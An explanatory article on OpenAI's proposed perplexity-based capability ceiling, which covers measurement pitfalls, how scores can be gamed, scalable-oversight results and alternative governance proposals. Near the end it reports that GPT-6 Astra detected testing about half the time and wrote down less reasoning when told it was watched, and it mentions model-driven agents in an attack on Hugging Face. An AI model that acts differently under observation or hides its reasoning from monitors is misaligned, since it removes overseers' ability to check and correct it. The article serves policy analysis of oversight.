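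Altman and Brockman's first principle is that there should be limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, surpasses human intelligence. These limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, Altman and Brockman think the test should be monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing and why.

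The first principle is the more unusual because it would limit the capability of even a perfectly aligned model. Altman and Brockman's reason is that something far beyond people's understanding may also be beyond their control. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, by contrast, lets a model become as capable as the company can make it, provided the safeguards are good enough.

"Relative to people" could mean relative to one expert, to a university, or to a university whose staff have AI tools. Business Standard notes that there is no agreed way to measure the gap. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the essay also leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what governments would do. In 2023, Altman and other OpenAI leaders were more specific, proposing international oversight with independent inspections. This time, in a post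 reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the plan "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

Both texts describe limits that only rise. It is unclear whether developers would have to lower a ceiling if monitoring got worse after they had raised it. They would still know how to build the more capable model, but they could withdraw it or restrict what it does.

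### How perplexity works

A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text. To measure perplexity, testers give the model text it has not seen before and record the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of *N* tokens:

**perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ... + ln p_N) ÷ N)**

If the model gives each correct token a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, the same uncertainty as a choice among eight equally likely options. The formula uses the geometric average of the probabilities, so a text of two tokens with probabilities of 1/4 and 1/16 also gives 8. Lower scores are better, so a limit on capability would be set as a minimum perplexity.

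OpenAI publishes the logarithm of this number, called log-perplexity, which is the same as the pretraining loss Kaplan discusses. The percentages below assume natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
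| A more recent model | 0.76 | 47% | New results in mathematics |
| Expected future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

These scores come from OpenAI's internal code. Only ten percentage points separate the model behind the first ChatGPT from one that does original mathematics, so small measurement errors matter a great deal. An error of 0.06 would be enough to confuse the mathematics model with one at the edge of the range where Pachocki expects new transformative abilities.

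The table also doesn't show that better prediction caused these abilities. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that nearly everything about the models has improved over time, so perplexity and mathematical skill would be correlated anyway. Pachocki himself says nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A threshold in the Preparedness Framework starts from a particular harm, whereas a perplexity limit would stop developers before they reached abilities that nobody can yet name. That aim is reasonable, but it makes the limit much harder to set.

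### Which text and whose tokens

Perplexity depends on the tokeniser, the software that cuts text into tokens. Suppose a model gives a whole passage a probability of 1 in 2³⁰⁰. If the tokeniser cuts the passage into 100 tokens, the average probability per token is 1 in 2³ and the perplexity is 8. If it cuts the same passage into 150 shorter tokens, the average is 1 in 2² and the perplexity is 4, even though the model has predicted the passage equally well.

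Dividing by the text's length in bytes instead removes this problem. If the passage is 400 bytes long, the result is 300 ÷ 400 = 0.75 bits per byte with either tokeniser. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested this measure for comparisons between companies. Microsoft could already compare one of its models with OpenAI's, because both use the same tokeniser and OpenAI let Microsoft use the same test text. Microsoft's model scored 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

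The choice of test text matters too. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI risk, objected that recent models train more heavily on code, so they may have improved more at predicting code than in overall capability. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested open-weight models, which anyone can download, on code, web pages and a mixture of other material. The three sets of scores were strongly correlated, and the choice among them made little difference to his main result. This suggests the problem is manageable, at least for open models. A common test set would still have to stay secret, because a model trained on it would score too well.

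A company could try to stay under a capability ceiling by raising its model's perplexity, which makes the model look less capable than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives that letter a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains one, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would easily notice this trick, but they would need access to the training data and methods to find subtler ones. It might also be unclear whether a company is cheating, for example if it trains its model to predict several tokens at once.

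### Capability gained after pretraining

Kaplan pointed out a larger gap, which is that pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model gains from later training. thezvi notes that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Most of the progress in that period came from reinforcement learning and from models that reason before answering. A perplexity limit set at GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all of it. Giving a model access to a web browser or a company's payment system doesn't change its perplexity either.

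Ivanov estimated how much progress such a limit would allow. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and measured the perplexity of the base model behind each. He fitted a line predicting each finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its base model's perplexity and its release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52 per cent of that pace would remain under the limit, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 per cent.

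If this holds for the leading companies, capping perplexity would roughly halve the speed of progress. The slowdown could easily be smaller, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more money into everything else. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to closed models. Larsen and colleagues think today's base models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build still smarter systems despite the cap.

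Larsen and colleagues also worry about an *overhang*, progress that builds up unused while a limit holds. If researchers found ways every six months to double what a given amount of computing power can achieve, a company could use a fourfold improvement at once when a one-year limit ended, and so could anyone who had stolen the methods. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better pretraining methods. But they support even the simple version, since the benefit of the time gained may outweigh the harm from the later jump, and developers could lift the limit gradually.

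Successive limits also couldn't be evenly spaced. No model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows the lowest possible error. If it were 0.60, going from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable error, and going from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half of the rest. Equal steps would therefore permit larger and larger gains in ability.

### A ceiling that oversight can raise

OpenAI's proposals combine a capability threshold with a governability limit. They set a ceiling on capability, and developers may go beyond it only once people can monitor models better. The ceiling would give inspectors a number to check, and better monitoring is the right reason to raise it.

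But this kind of ceiling does not limit expansion or automation below it. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models behind the attack on Hugging Face, and its base model scores about 0.82. A limit at 0.70 would not have restricted those agents, however many of them OpenAI ran.

The condition also refers to the *ability* to monitor, which OpenAI already had in July but didn't use. A useful milestone would therefore require developers to run the monitors wherever the model is running and to have enough staff to respond to their alerts.

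### Is oversight keeping pace?

*Scalable oversight* means supervising systems more capable than their overseers, often with the help of weaker AI systems that people trust. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues measured how well it works as the gap in ability grows. They had language models of different strengths play overseer and opponent in four games: a debate, the party game Mafia, a search for flaws hidden in code, and a war game. They rated the players with Elo scores, as in chess, and fitted curves showing how success depends on general ability.

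They then used the curves to study *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Such a chain is fragile. If each of three checks works 80 per cent of the time, all three work only 51 per cent of the time. At a total gap of 400 Elo points, which in chess means the stronger player takes about 91 per cent of the points, they calculated these success rates:

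| Game | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Hidden flaws in code | 10.0% |
| War game | 9.4% |

These are games between 2025 models, and real overseers have other tools, such as refusing an agent access to a payment system. But the spread in results between the games suggests that oversight depends heavily on the task, so a single milestone for "monitoring" might hide large weaknesses.

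Chain-of-thought monitoring works only if a model has to write its reasoning down. More recent evidence, collected in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), suggests that models whose base models predict text better can do more without writing out their reasoning. The correlation is strong, and if it reflects a real effect, each improvement in pretraining leaves less for a monitor to read. This is probably the best argument for using perplexity in particular, because perplexity would track the decline of a monitoring method that developers now rely on.

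OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), testers found that Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe. Pachocki expects both problems to get worse in the next generation.

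To meet any milestone for raising the ceiling, developers would have to show that a monitor works on models beyond it, which they haven't yet built. Success on today's models proves little if monitoring gets less reliable as the capability gap between supervisor and model widens. Developers could test for this by having a much weaker model supervise their best one and measuring what share of planted acts of sabotage it catches. If that share dropped sharply as the supervisor got weaker, they would have good reason not to raise the ceiling.

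### When every check needs the same understanding

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that if the gap in ability between a powerful AI system and the people overseeing it is big enough, courts, auditors and legislators might fail along with monitoring, and so might not catch what monitors miss.

The argument starts from what Rost calls *cognitive comparability*, a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. Theories of government usually take this for granted. When a parliament lets a central bank set interest rates, its members may know less economics than the bankers, but they can follow an explanation, judge the results and take the power back. Rost assesses such arrangements on six dimensions: legitimacy, accountability, the ability to correct or shut down the authority, freedom from domination, limits on its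 scope, and resilience under stress.

Rost then applies the same six to an imagined superintelligence with a limited governing role and finds structural failures in four. Better institutions might fix two of these, the limits on scope and resilience. The other two would need new political theory, because citizens couldn't follow the reasons for decisions and would permanently lack the means to contest them. On this view, even a benevolent superintelligence would dominate people, since it could interfere in their lives as it liked. This supports Altman and Brockman's claim that perfect alignment wouldn't be enough.

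The checks fail together because they all rely on people's capacity for oversight. Suppose a central bank is subject to three independent checks that each miss one serious error in ten. All three will miss the same error only once in a thousand cases. But if all three rely on people understanding the same explanation, and nobody understands it in one case out of ten, all three will miss one error in ten, and adding a fourth committee that relies on the same explanation wouldn't help.

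One reply is that people already control experts they don't understand. A patient can't follow a surgeon's reasoning but can look at survival rates or ask another surgeon. Rost would answer that judging a track record also takes some understanding, and that the second surgeon is comparable to the first. For a superintelligence, the second opinion would have to come from another AI, which brings back the problem of nested oversight.

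The reply is stronger for narrow tasks. If an AI system designs a bridge, engineers can load-test the bridge without knowing how the system arrived at the design. Rost's analysis is a conceptual argument about an AI with political authority, and it doesn't specify the capability level at which the checks begin to fail. It therefore supports having a ceiling but gives no basis for choosing between 0.70 and 0.60.

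### Aguirre's alternative: limit the combination

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes a different limit in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He argues that the danger lies in combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. Under his proposal, developers could keep building systems that have one or two of these. A program that predicts protein shapes is highly intelligent but narrow, a driverless car is autonomous but only drives, and a chatbot that waits for each question is general but not autonomous.

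This approach fits governability better than a ceiling on intelligence alone. People can test a narrow system against known answers, and a passive one gives them time to read its output before anyone acts on it. It would also allow much more progress in medicine and science than a limit on all advanced models.

The rule's weak point is that autonomy is easy to add. A company can turn a chatbot into an agent with a fairly simple program that gives it tools and lets it keep working without further prompts. The rule would therefore have to cover everyone who uses a model, including people who had downloaded or stolen it. To address this, Aguirre would add caps on computing power, including 10²⁷ operations for training, and strict liability for companies whose systems combine all three properties. Training the largest models now takes about that many operations, so the cap would affect new ones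 immediately.

Regulators would also need a cutoff for each property. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate Claude with tools 3 out of 5 for both autonomy and generality, in the middle of each scale, where a rule is hardest to write. Customers pay for this combination of properties when they buy an agent, so companies would resist Aguirre's line at least as strongly as OpenAI's.

### Who would agree to stop

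A perplexity limit has a practical advantage over most safety tests because developers can track loss while a model is still training. Kaplan says they can also use loss to forecast how strong the model will be after pretraining. A company could therefore stop training before the model exceeds the limit, instead of discovering a dangerous ability afterwards. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December, but he warned that using loss as the basis for a limit has drawbacks that a complete system would have to offset.

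Competition is a bigger obstacle than measurement, as it was for Anthropic's promise to pause. 80,000 Hours points out that OpenAI's framework lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI replies that this is why the industry needs shared standards, and cites the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause.

Shared standards would protect a company only if its rivals also kept to them. Microsoft and Anthropic followed OpenAI in publishing scores, but a company gives up far less by publishing a score than by stopping at a limit. A law could bind every American developer, though covering foreign developers would require a separate agreement. The Straits Times reports that the Democrats' gains in the November elections may lead to more scrutiny of AI companies, but that President Trump opposes broad restrictions.

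OpenAI also has an interest in where the limit is set. It chose the measure, and its next internal model already scores better than its released ones. A limit just beyond that model would restrict OpenAI little at first while stopping any rival from overtaking it. But a ceiling, like Amodei's speed limit, would mainly hold back whichever company was ahead, so a company trying to protect its lead would be unlikely to want one.

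The suspicion would be easier to dismiss if someone other than OpenAI took the measurements. Outsiders can't check its published scores because the test text is OpenAI's private code. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test set, and they would want a third party to decide whether a company had crossed the limit. That party would also need to judge the monitoring milestone. Otherwise, each company would decide for itself when it understood its models well enough to build the next one.
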